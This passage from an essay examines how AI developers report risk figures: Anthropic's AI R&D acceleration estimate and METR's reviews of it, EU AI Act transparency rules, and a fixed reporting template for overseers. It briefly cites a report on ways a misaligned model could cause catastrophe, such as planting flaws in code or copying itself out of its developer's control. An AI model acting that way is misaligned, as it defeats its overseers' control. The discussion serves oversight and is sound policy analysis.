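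Part of this dispute is about format. "Less than 2" and "roughly 2" are both true of 1.97, but "less than 2" would also be true of 1.1. The public version also left out the admission that the factor might exceed 2, which is a matter of content and probably the more serious problem. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would leave nearly an even chance that the real figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which lowers that chance, but a reader of the public version had no reason to think the chance was substantial.

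"Not yet" is also only a partial answer, because the threshold covers expected progress as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it as applying if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

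The comparison period matters as much as the factor. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the same finding as a comparison with the previous twelve months. The rate in either period may not be the "fastest sustained rate" in the threshold. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. The benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

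Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This figure reflects how fast they feel they work, and they may still have to wait for a training run to finish. A company could quote the 12 to investors and "less than 2" to a regulator without contradicting itself.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) found a plainer error in Anthropic's February report: the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample and coarse answer options. It agreed that the risk was "very low", but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A better format could have shown the missing answer, but the survey would still have been uninformative.

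Outside review helps, although the developer may control what reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative and saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

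### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring and medicine as high-risk, but usually not ordinary coding assistants. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output.

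Article 14 requires the system's design to let overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

Neither article specifies a format. Developers can choose whether to report percentages or counts, and success or failure rates, and can largely choose which measures of accuracy to use. For instance, a developer could report a monitor's detection rate but leave out how often its warnings are right. A regulator could argue that this omission keeps overseers from interpreting a warning correctly, but the text doesn't settle whether that argument would hold.

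The organization that uses the system therefore makes much of the choice. It knows how often faults occur in its own work, so it can replace a developer's test result with the chance that a warning is correct in that setting. Its own interests can also influence the format. A hospital that wants quicker decisions may prefer reassuring displays, while one that fears lawsuits may put a warning on every output to shift blame to the doctor.

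### A template fixed in advance

One remedy is to fix the format before anyone knows the results, and to have someone who doesn't gain from acceptance do it. A template for a coding agent's database changes might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the reporter can no longer choose |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes, always per 1,000 | 930 right, 70 wrong | The more flattering side, or a convenient denominator |
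| Word with its range | Moderate (20 to 100 wrong in 1,000) | A softer word |
| Reference class and period | This agent's database changes, last month | An easier set of tasks |
| Basis | Count from 1,000 checked changes | Passing off a guess as a record |
| Omissions | Two changes still under review | Leaving out awkward cases silently |

If an update cut serious failures from 4 to 2 in 1,000, the same template would prevent the developer from reporting only "half as many". It would also make successive reports comparable, as long as nobody changed the ranges or thresholds between them.

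The main objection to a fixed template is that it can hide what is unusual about a case. Suppose a database change would overwrite the only backup. The template would still show the risk of a fault as 70 in 1,000, although a fault would do far more harm than usual. A free-text field would let the reporter mention the backup, but the reporter could also use it to play down a high risk. The organization could limit the field to reasons for extra caution, though this would lead to some needless checks.

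Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's August report, which examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control. He thinks the list is useful but doubts that ruling out these eight rules out everything else, especially when the company designed its safeguards with them in mind. Filling in a template with eight fixed categories would likewise not rule out risks outside them.

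There are also no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A required field for a rate per 1,000 would push the author to invent a number. The template should therefore accept a wide range marked "judgement", or a statement that nobody has a sound estimate.

Researchers have tested several parts of a fixed template separately, with good results for printing numerical ranges beside probability words and for using the same denominator across risks. Fact boxes are the closest thing to a complete template, but the experiments tested them on patients or the public, with neutral authors. No published trial seems to have compared a fixed template with reports written by people who gain from acceptance.

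Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could pay reporters for each AI output that an overseer accepts, and give them accurate figures about its risk. Half of the reporters could use any true wording, and the other half would fill in the template. Overseers would lose money for accepting faulty outputs and for checking sound ones. A few outputs should have dangers that the template has no field for, because ordinary cases alone would not reveal the harm that critics of templates expect.
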